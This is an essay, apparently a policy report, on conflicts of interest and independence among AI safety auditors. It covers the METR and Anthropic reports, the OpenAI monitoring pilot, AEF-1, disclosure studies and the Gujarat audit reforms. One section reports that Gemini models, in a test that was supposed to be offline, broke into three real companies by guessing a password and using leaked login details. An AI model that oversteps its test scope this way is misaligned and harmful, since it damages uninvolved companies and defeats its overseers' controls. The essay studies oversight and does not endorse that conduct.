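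METR separately objected that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration overall. It had read both that version and a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2", while Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

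Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers a more reassuring impression than the company's own analysis supported. METR could point this out only because it had seen the private version. A captured auditor would probably have let it pass, because the gap between the two descriptions was small and defensible.

Some METR staff went further. Ajeya Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, the company appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against that policy. An organisation that mainly wanted to stay on good terms with its host would have found Cotra's statement awkward.

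### The pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had less freedom to publish after their three-week pilot at OpenAI, which ended on 11 August. Their two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. But OpenAI kept the full 61-page report private, and the researchers could not disclose any redactions it made to the short public summary.

The summary appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. It covered OpenAI's monitoring system as it existed on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that system during the pilot. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to CNA. Readers in October therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the current system.

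Whether METR and Redwood were faithful to their mandate depends on what the mandate was. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that they said they had not intended the pilot to provide full public transparency. If the aim was to help OpenAI improve its monitoring and to test a way of working together, a detailed private report was the right product. Such a report is much less useful as a check on behalf of the public. OpenAI nevertheless described the collaboration as part of its approach to independent testing, which encourages people to treat it as a public check.

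METR and Redwood told readers about the limits they had accepted. A reader who knows that the summary may contain undisclosed redactions can give it less weight. OpenAI's November agreements improved on these terms, at least for Apollo.

### The Gemini incident

In May 2026, Google's Gemini models broke into the systems of three real companies during a test by Irregular, a security firm based in Tel Aviv, and no auditor published anything about the incident. The test was supposed to run without internet access, but Irregular had mistakenly left a connection open. One of the companies had the same name as a fictional company in the test, and Gemini guessed a password to get in. It found login details for the other two in public online repositories, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google said that Gemini stopped each time without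 causing harm.

Irregular told all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). It is unclear when Irregular noticed, or whether Google had noticed earlier. In a statement quoted in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google's Heather Adkins said the company had made sure the three victims knew. Google also said it had notified the authorities, but did not publicly say when. The public found out in mid-September, about seven weeks after Irregular's warning, when the Wall Street Journal broke the story and Google confirmed it. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, described the cause as human error.

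It is also unclear whether any law or contract required Google or Irregular to tell the public. The companies whose systems Gemini entered had the strongest claim to be told, and Google says it told them. Google argued that it did not have to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. This is a weak reason, because outsiders cannot confirm that the checks worked if they don't know about the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed similar incidents in Irregular's tests before Google confirmed its own.

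Irregular's contracts may have required it only to tell its clients. But it also had a reason to keep quiet, since the mistake in the test was partly or wholly its own and publicity could have lost it business. In Tirole's model, the worker has to pay for the supervisor to hide what the supervisor knows. Here, publicity could have embarrassed both sides, so neither would have needed to offer the other anything for its silence. Irregular may still have stayed silent simply because it was following ordinary rules of client confidentiality.

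### Judging auditors by what they publish

Irregular's silence would not count against it in a survey of published audits, because there is no report to assess. Any attempt to judge auditors by their publications has the same problem.

Developers largely decide who reviews them and how often, and a developer that invites nobody gets no bad reviews. METR's list of updates from October 2025 to early November 2026 contains seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, safeguards and risk reports, three of OpenAI's work, and none devoted to Google, Meta or xAI, although METR's Frontier Risk Report did cover Google and Meta. Counting published criticisms could therefore make Anthropic's safety problems look the worst, mainly because Anthropic has given METR more to criticise.

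Refused engagements are even harder to see. If an auditor turns down a developer's terms as too restrictive, neither side has to announce it, and the auditor may prefer to say nothing in the hope of a better offer next year. Published reports therefore come from auditors who accepted the terms available, and stricter auditors may be missing.

Readers usually cannot see drafts either. METR (2025) explained that both Anthropic's first sabotage report and METR's review of it went through several revisions as the two organisations exchanged comments and evidence. A reader of the final text cannot tell which changes corrected mistakes and which, if any, softened fair criticisms. Even the two versions of the May 2026 review, which differ in what they assume about Anthropic's corrections, show only part of the process. METR does not appear to have published the list of disagreements from March or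 the draft from 14 April.

Suppose auditors carry out 20 reviews of AI developers and find something serious in ten of them. If the developers get five of those ten reports toned down, the public will see five critical reports and 15 mild ones. The five critical reports will look like proof that auditors are free to speak, even though the public never saw the serious findings from the other five. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are good evidence that it can publish some unwelcome findings, but they cannot show how many others, if any, never reached the public.

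Later events will rarely show whether an auditor was right, because safety reviews usually estimate the chance of something rare. Suppose an auditor says a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe when the true chance is 10%. There will probably be no catastrophe, and the auditor will look right. If the auditor makes the same mistake about 20 models with independent risks, there is still a 12% chance that none of them causes a catastrophe. A long run of good luck could lead people to trust the auditor more.

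Part of METR's November estimate is easier to test. It relies on benchmark scores from models that Anthropic had not released, and once the company releases those models, outsiders can run the benchmarks themselves and check whether the models improved as fast as METR reported. They could not tell from the scores how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and most of the evidence on that question is still redacted.

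## Conflict-of-interest rules: disclosure, recusal and waiting periods

AI auditors have mostly had to write their own conflict-of-interest rules. In September 2026, KPBS reported that evaluators had no uniform rules for handling potential conflicts. Their rules rely mainly on disclosure, which tells readers about a conflict and lets them decide how much it matters. Some also use recusal, which takes the conflicted person off the assessment. Other professions add cooling-off periods, which bar people for a fixed time from moving between an auditor and the company it audits.

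### AEF-1 and the open letter

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum last updated on 4 December 2025, is the closest thing to a common standard. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to use it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, point out that organisations already able to meet such standards have done most of the drafting. They are concerned about evaluators in poorer countries, but conflict rules raise a similar worry, because evaluators are unlikely to ban something that many of them do.

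Two clauses of AEF-1 that Bak-Coleman quotes are about conflicts of interest. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". An ordinary fee would not normally amount to control, though a fee that made up nearly all of an evaluator's income arguably could. Much of AEF-1 deals with other matters. Under it, for example, an evaluator should at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and should control the scope, methods and presentation of results.

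Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". This includes disclosing any shares in the evaluator held by a competitor of the developer, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also currently works for the developer or a direct competitor. A checklist at the end of the document repeats the employment question. Section 2.4 requires only disclosure, unlike the clause on control, which is a prohibition.

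The Forum's position on contingent pay is clearest in the open letter it published on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions for credible embedded evaluation:

- Evaluators should be independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts. Developers should not own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them, and no payment or reward may depend on the findings.
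- Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to talk to the board without a filter, and developers may redact only for a limited time and for narrow reasons such as security or privacy.
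- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's senior risk staff, including candid one-on-one conversations with employees.

The specific bans in the first condition apply to organisations. If an individual evaluator has a job offer or shares, the letter requires only that the conflict be disclosed and mitigated, and doesn't say how. The fourth condition is unusual for a conflict-of-interest rule because it protects the auditor instead of restricting her. If a developer cannot punish a frank report, the auditor has less to gain from softening it.

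Some signatories, including the chief executives of Transluce and Vals AI, run organisations that would get more work if developers followed the letter. This is a reason to read the call for several embedded organisations with some care. But many of the other signatories are university researchers, and the ban on other commercial business would cost some evaluators money.

### METR's test and Apollo's rule

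METR discloses the conflicts it cannot remove and judges how serious they are by asking whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less. Apollo Research recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in the organisation under evaluation.

METR's test covers far more, since it can take account of a friendship, an old job, a quarrel and how much the person contributed. But METR's own staff have to imagine what the outsider would think. The forensic experts typically thought that bias was a problem for people in other jobs, so they would have been poor at this, and auditors may be no better. A small organisation in the middle of a project also has a practical reason to decide that an outsider wouldn't mind. METR could reduce this problem by asking a real outsider about serious cases.

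Apollo's rule leaves less room for self-deception, at least where the person's interest is obvious. It is harder to apply to small interests. Google's parent company is publicly traded, so almost anyone with a pension in an index fund has a small financial interest in it. Apollo presumably doesn't recuse all of them, so somebody has to decide which interests count. The rule also doesn't mention friends or former colleagues, and recusing individuals cannot remove Apollo's own interest in being hired again.

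SecureBio follows AEF-1 and adds rules of its own. It keeps some of its test tasks private and does not let developers redact its results to hide unfavourable findings. It withholds material that would be dangerous to publish, which it identifies from a fixed set of refusals or by consulting academics, civil society and governments. People other than the developer can therefore influence what stays secret. But SecureBio works in the lowest tier of Anthropic's scheme, where Anthropic must approve publication, so SecureBio may have to threaten to withdraw if the two disagree.

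### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman's post describes a hypothetical evaluator whose sister offers him a job at her company. He gave her his shares in the company when he left it, and a company investor's charity funds his new organisation. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of these ties.

AEF-1's questions don't cover past jobs or pending offers. Because the employment question uses the word "simultaneously", someone who has just resigned can truthfully answer "No". An evaluator who hid a job offer would still break the general duty to disclose potential conflicts. But that duty depends on evaluators to recognise conflicts that no question mentions, and people who feel sure of their own fairness are the least likely to do so.

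He is also right that section 2.2 does not bar control by a competitor. This may be an oversight, because the employment question and the rule on disclosing shareholdings both mention competitors. The Forum could fix this by adding a few words.

AEF-1 appears to count shares that a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant holds directly. Only the general duty would cover a sister's shares or a close friend's job. The specific questions also leave out donors' stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also raises evaluators' wish to be invited back, but a questionnaire can do little about this because nearly every evaluator would have to admit to it.

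He is less fair when he compares AEF-1's 19 pages with the roughly one-page conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), because much of AEF-1 deals with access and method. His complaint that AEF-1's 39 references hardly touch the large literature on conflicts of interest is more serious, since other professions have already dealt with most of these gaps.

AEF-1 sets a low standard, even for a minimum one, because it has no question about job talks. The Forum does not appear to have replied publicly to the December post, but its members could correctly point out that AEF-1 sets only minimum conditions and that the September letter said "far more work will be necessary".

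### Look-back periods and cooling-off periods

Medical and scientific journals ask authors about past interests as well as current ones. Bak-Coleman notes that PNAS treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. The ICMJE's disclosure form covers the previous 36 months. *Nature* also asks about anticipated employment with an organisation that could gain or lose from the paper. An AI evaluator answering these questions would have to disclose both a job she had left two years earlier and one she was about to start.

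The cutoff of a look-back period is arbitrary, since loyalty to former colleagues does not end after 48 months. But a fixed cutoff means the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether her old job still creates a conflict.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act goes further than disclosure. An accounting firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another top financial officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the new audit began. The company can still hire its auditor's staff, but may then have to find another auditor. In AI, this approach would avoid a legal problem with banning auditors from taking such jobs. METR, for example, is based in California, where the law voids most contracts that stop people from joining another employer.

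The one-year limit would have made no difference at Enron, because its chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had joined from Arthur Andersen about ten years before the company collapsed. Research on such moves made before the Act is divided. Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams reported in 2004 that companies with a former partner of their audit firm among their officers or directors made larger accounting adjustments of the kind managers can use to improve results. In 2005, Marshall Geiger and colleagues found no such pattern at companies that hired financial executives straight from their auditor.

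Copying the rule could backfire in AI. A listed company must have an audit, so losing its auditor is a nuisance, but a developer that voluntarily invited a strict auditor might be glad to lose it. The developer could get rid of the auditor for a year by hiring one of the auditor's evaluators into a senior job. A safer version would keep the auditor and penalize the developer, for example by requiring it to pay for a second review of the departed evaluator's work.

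Under a standard from 2000, American accountants must also promptly tell their firm if they discuss a job with a client they audit. The firm must take them off the audit while they negotiate, and then review their work to check whether they were sceptical enough. AI auditors could adopt this rule without a new law, and it would have settled how METR should handle its evaluator's talks with Anthropic.

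*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) also suggests contractual cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators, but to protect developers' secrets. A period designed for that purpose would stop an evaluator embedded at Anthropic from moving to OpenAI, but would still let her take a job at Anthropic, which is the greater threat to her independence. Anyone judging an evaluator's independence by her cooling-off period therefore needs to know which moves it forbids.

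### One evaluator under different rules

Petra, a hypothetical evaluator, left a developer 14 months ago and sold her shares in it, but her husband still owns $200,000 worth. She now works for an auditor that wants her to help assess the developer, which has just offered her a job. She has not yet accepted or refused the offer.

| Rules | The job she left | Her husband's shares | The pending offer |
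|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | General duty to disclose; no specific question | Disclosure | General duty to disclose; no specific question |
| Open letter | Disclose and mitigate | Disclose and mitigate | Disclose and mitigate |
| METR's policy | Mitigate if possible, otherwise disclose | Mitigate if possible, otherwise disclose | Mitigate if possible, otherwise disclose |
| Apollo's rule | No recusal | Recusal if Apollo treats them as her interest | Recusal if Apollo counts an offer as a financial interest |
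| American rules for financial auditors | She may not audit the period when she worked there | He must sell, or she must stay off the audit | She must leave the audit while she considers it |

If Petra is conscientious, she discloses all three under any of the AI rules, but she could fill in AEF-1's checklist without mentioning the old job or the offer. Only the accounting rules would certainly take her off the assessment, although they are quite lenient about her old job, since she could audit anything the company did after she left.

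METR's approach would probably work best if the auditor's employer took mitigation seriously. She can't change her past employment, and her husband may struggle to sell shares in a private company. But she can refuse the offer, and the offer probably gives her more to lose from a frank report than the shares do. If the company promises to repeat the offer after publication, she still has as much reason to please it as before.

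### Whether disclosure works

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in a 2005 paper, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance. Their advisers, who could examine it closely, sent them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. Others earned more if the estimator guessed high, and the researchers disclosed this incentive to half of the estimators paired with them.

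| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Estimator's average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

The conflict raised the average suggestion by $3.68, and disclosure raised it by another $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by $6.02, compared with $3.35 for those who didn't. The extra $2.67 did not offset the extra $4 of exaggeration, so the informed estimators' guesses ended up higher.

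Cain and colleagues offered two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Advisers may have felt entitled to push their own interest once the estimator had been warned, and they may have inflated their advice because they expected the estimator to discount it. An AI auditor could react in either way. For example, she might feel that she had fulfilled her duty to the reader by disclosing her job talks, and then worry less about whether her conclusions were too favorable.

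The experiment leaves out several features of a real audit. The advisers were students rather than members of a profession, they could not refuse the conflict, and the estimators could not punish them. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang let investors in a similar experiment pay to penalise their advisers, and reported in 2009 that disclosure combined with penalties did reduce biased advice. In AI auditing, donors and governments could impose a similar penalty if they were willing to drop an auditor over a conflict.

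In 2014, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein instead let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. This is probably the best argument for disclosure in AI auditing, because evaluators can often avoid a conflict. An evaluator who knows that the report will disclose her job talks with the audited company may postpone them until after publication. In that case the rule has prevented a conflict during the audit, even though readers never see a disclosure.

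Disclosure seems to help readers less. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues gave authors' conflict-of-interest statements to some reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and withheld them from others. The trial covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers. The reviewers were experts in the subject, but knowing about the conflicts made no measurable difference to their quality scores, which averaged 2.74 out of 5 with the statements and 2.70 without them.

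The reviewers may have thought the conflicts unimportant or not known how to allow for them. Readers of METR's November assessment had the second problem. They could learn that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but not whether this made the estimate of a doubling too high, too low or neither. The disclosure would be more useful if it also described the evaluator's part in the work and who had checked it.

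Disclosure also depends on honest answers. In 2018 José Baselga resigned as chief medical officer of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre after The New York Times and ProPublica reported that he had left millions of dollars in industry payments out of his disclosures in dozens of articles. The reporters could check his disclosures because American law requires drug companies to report their payments to doctors in a public database. AI developers have no duty to publish what they pay evaluators, and outsiders cannot look up who owns shares in a private company.

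### The cost of strict rules

Recusal is safer than disclosure, but it reduces the number of eligible experts. Suppose 40 people in the world could lead a review of how a developer monitors its AI agents. Twelve of them worked for a developer in the past three years, ten own shares in one, and six have a partner or close relative who works at one. A rule that excludes all three groups would leave between 12 people, if the groups don't overlap, and 28, if they overlap as much as possible. The true figure would probably be in between, since former employees often keep shares.

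Extending the rules to cover ties to competitors would make the shortage of auditors worse. Someone who has just left Google can assess Anthropic if the rules cover only ties to the company under review. Under the broader rules, she couldn't assess any frontier developer, because they all compete with one another. A ban on shareholdings could also exclude some former employees for years, because of the limits on selling shares that Koivula and Tlaie describe.

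A developer would also benefit if strict rules left only auditors who didn't understand its systems. They would probably record fewer problems, as the less experienced factory auditors did.

According to Bak-Coleman, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a medical guideline panel member with a tie to a relevant company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. The rule also covers ties to companies with competing products. An AI auditor could use Petra in the same way. She could tell the team which logs to ask for and explain how the monitoring system works, while colleagues without ties decided what the evidence meant and negotiated the redactions. This would protect the report only if some of those colleagues knew enough to notice when her explanation was wrong.

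## Changing who selects, pays and checks the auditor

Disclosure and recusal still let the developer choose its auditor and, often, pay it. Another approach is to take those powers away, so that the auditor has less to gain from softening a finding. The best evidence that this can work comes from pollution inspection in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the most polluting kinds of factory in the state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm, which was supposed to measure pollution on three visits and report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for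 an audit that typically cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, described a two-year experiment that they ran with the board at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

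- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and always unannounced. The researchers called these repeat visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

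The researchers also ran backchecks in the old system to test its auditors' honesty. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but in the backchecks, 59% were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5% of all readings.

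Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from a truthful report. Honest audits of AI developers may likewise change little unless someone acts on them.

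Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each of the four parts separately, so they tested them together. Their experiment therefore cannot show what random assignment or pooled payment would achieve alone. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, and auditors in the old system became more accurate after a surprise backcheck at one of their plants, but neither comparison was randomised. The researchers also argued that the parts depend on one another. A plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if the money comes from a pool, and auditors whom nobody checks may take a higher fee without reporting more accurately.

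Gujarat later adopted only some of the reforms tested in the experiment. The board approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, and they took effect in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee. But the board had not introduced on-site backchecks by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which funded the study, suggested that a shortage of money or staff and the influence of existing auditors might explain the delay. The experiment is much weaker evidence for this reduced version, because it lacks the backchecks that would catch an auditor who still lies.

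India's national audit rules of 2025 also use random selection, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But the rules do not address conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid, as Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out.

AI auditing differs from pollution auditing in ways that limit how far the Gujarat results apply. Many Gujarat auditors were deliberately making up numbers, and better incentives can change that. Incentives may have much less effect on an AI auditor who has sincerely come to share a developer's view. The Gujarat auditors also spent only about three days a year at each plant, so they had little time to grow loyal to its staff. Most importantly, a second team could check their readings by measuring the same chimney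 again, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe in this way.

### Backchecking an AI audit

Parts of an AI audit can still be repeated. Suppose an auditor runs 200 tests on a model and submits the results. A team from another organisation then picks 20 of the tests at random and repeats them. The auditor knows this will happen but not which tests the team will pick.

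The table shows the chance of catching an auditor who has softened some of the results. The last column assumes that repeating a softened test reveals the problem only 80% of the time.

| Softened results out of 200 | Chance that the second team repeats at least one | Chance of exposure if a repeat works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 3 | 27% | 22% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
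| 10 | 66% | 57% |

In the earlier example of an auditor with a $3 million engagement, softening results became unprofitable once the chance of exposure passed 18%. If a failed backcheck would cost the auditor the same $5 million as any other exposure, backchecks alone would make it unprofitable to soften three or more results, but softening only one would still be profitable.

This gap is serious because an auditor under pressure may need to change only the one result that would delay a release. The second team could close most of it by always repeating the few tests that the main conclusion depends on and choosing the rest at random. This would raise the chance of repeating the decisive test from 10% to 100% with little extra work.

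The second team would need the same version of the model and the same access as the auditor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version without warning when their computers are overloaded. If the second team tested a different version, an honest auditor could appear to have cheated, so the developer would have to keep an unchanged copy of the model until the backcheck was over. The second team would also have to allow for chance, because models can respond differently each time. If the auditor reports three failures in 1,000 runs and the second team finds five, the difference is no reason for suspicion, but 30 would need an explanation.

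Backchecking also requires a second team that has no reason to protect the auditor. Duflo and colleagues warned that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. The risk is greater in AI, where many evaluators know one another and the second team may want the same developer's permission for its own work. Neither the auditor nor the developer should choose or pay the second team.

Even a perfect backcheck would cover only part of the auditor's work. It could show that the auditor misreported how often a model failed, but not whether the auditor chose the right tests or whether three failures in 1,000 are acceptable. It could not reveal what an employee would have said if no manager had been in the building. It also could not confirm or refute METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic.

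A second team could read the same evidence and write its own conclusion before seeing the auditor's. A disagreement between the two would not prove that the auditor had softened its conclusion. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made inspectors more consistent, so some of this disagreement is avoidable.

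Paying auditors for accuracy has the same limit. It could reward an AI auditor for reporting test results correctly. But if the pay also depended on judgements, the auditor would earn more by guessing what the second team would write, and both teams might settle on the conventional view.

### A pooled fund

In 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed that an AI Assessment Fund, rather than the developers, select and pay auditors. The leading AI companies would each contribute, for instance, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at roughly $10 million to $50 million. Contributions would grow with that spending, so at that rate a company that invested $200 billion in a year would owe $100 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and would decide who qualified as an auditor.

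A pool weakens the auditor's financial incentive to please the developer. Suppose a frank report raises the auditor's chance of losing its $3 million engagement by 3 percentage points with a pool, instead of 30 without one. Frankness would then cost the auditor $90,000 on average instead of $900,000, and softening would stop paying once the chance of exposure passed 1.8% instead of 18%. If a second team repeated a tenth of the tests, even an auditor who softened only one test out of 200 would face a 10% chance of exposure, enough to make softening unprofitable with the pool but not without it. Pooled payment and backchecks therefore work much better together than either does alone.

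A pool does not stop developers from offering jobs to auditors, nor can it force developers to give them access. METR, for example, takes no fees from developers but still depends on their invitations.

The fund could also come to depend on its contributors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. If contributions were voluntary and five companies paid equal shares, one unhappy company could cut the budget by a fifth by leaving. The fund's managers would then have a reason to prefer lenient auditors. A compulsory levy would remove this threat and stop companies from avoiding the cost by never joining, but it would need a law.

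A successful fund might also become the main customer of nearly every auditor. For example, if its managers thought sabotage by AI models was far-fetched, few auditors could afford to study it. Independent donations would therefore remain useful, even though some donors have conflicts of interest.

Brundage and colleagues consider several other payers, including regulators, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and insurers. They find insurers especially promising because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But an insurer loses only what it has to pay out, so it has less reason to care about harm above its policy limit or harm for which nobody can hold the developer liable. Koivula and Tlaie also doubt that ordinary insurance fits potentially global risks, and they want clearer liability laws first. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model because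 there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

### Assignment by a regulator or by lot

A developer that no longer pays its auditor can still reward leniency if it chooses the next auditor. Raji and colleagues describe this problem in vehicle testing, where car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. Owners are also less likely to return to an emissions station that gives them a bad result, so a strict station loses customers even if every station charges the same price.

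If someone other than the audited company assigns the auditor, a reputation for leniency no longer brings in work. A regulator can match the auditor to the task, but its officials may have favourites, or answer to a minister who wants AI investment and so prefers a mild report. A lottery prevents favouritism but can't match auditors to tasks by skill. This mattered little in Gujarat, where all the auditors measured the same pollutants. In AI, a lottery could assign biosecurity experts to inspect a system for monitoring software agents.

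The obvious compromise is for a public body to list the auditors who are qualified for a task and have no serious conflicts, and draw one at random. The draw achieves less when the list is short. If only three organisations can do the work, the current auditor has a one in three chance of being drawn again, and the developer will soon know all three. The developer could also get the auditor it wants by objecting to the other two on security grounds.

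Some security objections would be justified, since a random draw could give a developer's secrets to an organisation that cannot protect them. The public body could therefore set security standards before the draw and rule on objections itself. The developer would also have to agree in advance to accept whichever auditor is drawn. Otherwise it could withhold access until it got a more agreeable one.

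### Several auditors on one question

Developers could also embed teams from several organisations, as the AI Evaluator Forum requested in its letter. If two teams separately assess whether a monitoring system would catch sabotage, each knows that if it leaves out a finding, the other may report it. This makes omissions more likely to be exposed, even without formal backchecks.

Several auditors can also catch honest mistakes. Suppose each team has a 60% chance of finding a certain weakness. One team will miss it 40% of the time, while two teams that work independently will both miss it only 16% of the time. But if the teams trained in the same places, share the same fears and use the same tests, they may make the same mistakes, and the chance that both miss the weakness could be close to 40%. The second team should therefore differ from the first in these respects.

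OpenAI's four assessors are examining different questions. This covers more subjects than four audits of the same question would, but it offers much less protection against an auditor softening a finding. Having two auditors examine the same question would be impractical for most subjects, because it uses twice as many scarce experts, takes more of the developer's time and gives more people access to its secrets. It makes most sense for the few questions whose answers could stop a release.

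The teams can also undermine the arrangement by comparing findings. An auditor with an alarming result may moderate it after hearing that the other team found nothing. Each team could prevent this by giving its conclusions to a third party before seeing the other's. A developer that controls renewals can defeat the arrangement even more simply by rehiring only the team with the milder findings.

### Rotation and guaranteed terms

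Rotation means replacing auditors after a fixed period, before they become too attached to the company or too invested in their own earlier judgements. Koivula and Tlaie recommend it for assessors who work with a single AI company, and they note that companies listed in the United Kingdom have similar duties.

The evidence from financial auditing on rotating auditors is mixed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made American audit firms rotate the partner who leads each audit, but it didn't make companies change firms, although three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of mandatory rotation. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found relatively few benefits from rotating partners. But companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change of partner, which suggests that a new partner notices errors the old one missed. Other studies emphasise the knowledge of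 a company that is lost when its auditors leave. Carcello and Nagy found that fraudulent accounts were more common in an audit firm's first three years with a client, which is another reason not to rotate too quickly.

Rotation weakens an auditor's ties to one company but does not remove the incentive to please future clients. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors filed false reports despite a three-year rotation limit because they still had to find other plants willing to hire them.

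AI auditors need time to learn a developer's systems, so they would need longer terms than pollution auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they have a lot to learn about a client. Rotating whole audit organisations would also be difficult, because there are so few and each change would give another organisation access to the developer's secrets.

Rotating individuals is easier. If a team of six replaced two members every six months, nobody would stay longer than 18 months, and four of the six would always have at least six months' experience. The auditor would have to supply four new people a year for each developer, which is a lot for an organisation as small as METR. The newcomers would also learn much of what they know from colleagues already used to the developer's way of thinking.

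A guaranteed term addresses a different problem, the threat of losing the engagement. A developer could promise an auditor three years of access and let an outside body decide whether a security breach or poor work justified ending it early. The auditor could then publish a harsh report in the first year without losing access in the second. Apollo's four months at OpenAI don't provide that security, because Apollo soon has to negotiate again.

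If the term is renewable, the pressure returns as the term nears its end. A single non-renewable term avoids this and ensures that auditors rotate. But the public may then be stuck for years with an auditor who is mediocre or has grown too friendly with the developer, because these faults are harder to prove than a security breach. The developer could also technically keep its promise while answering questions slowly or sending incomplete data, so the contract would need to specify which systems the auditor can see and how quickly the developer must respond.

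### The board and protection from retaliation

Managers can also influence an audit by controlling what the auditor sees and what the directors hear about it. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which inspections by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asked for direct access to the board, which would let an auditor report such interference and would take up little more than the directors' time.

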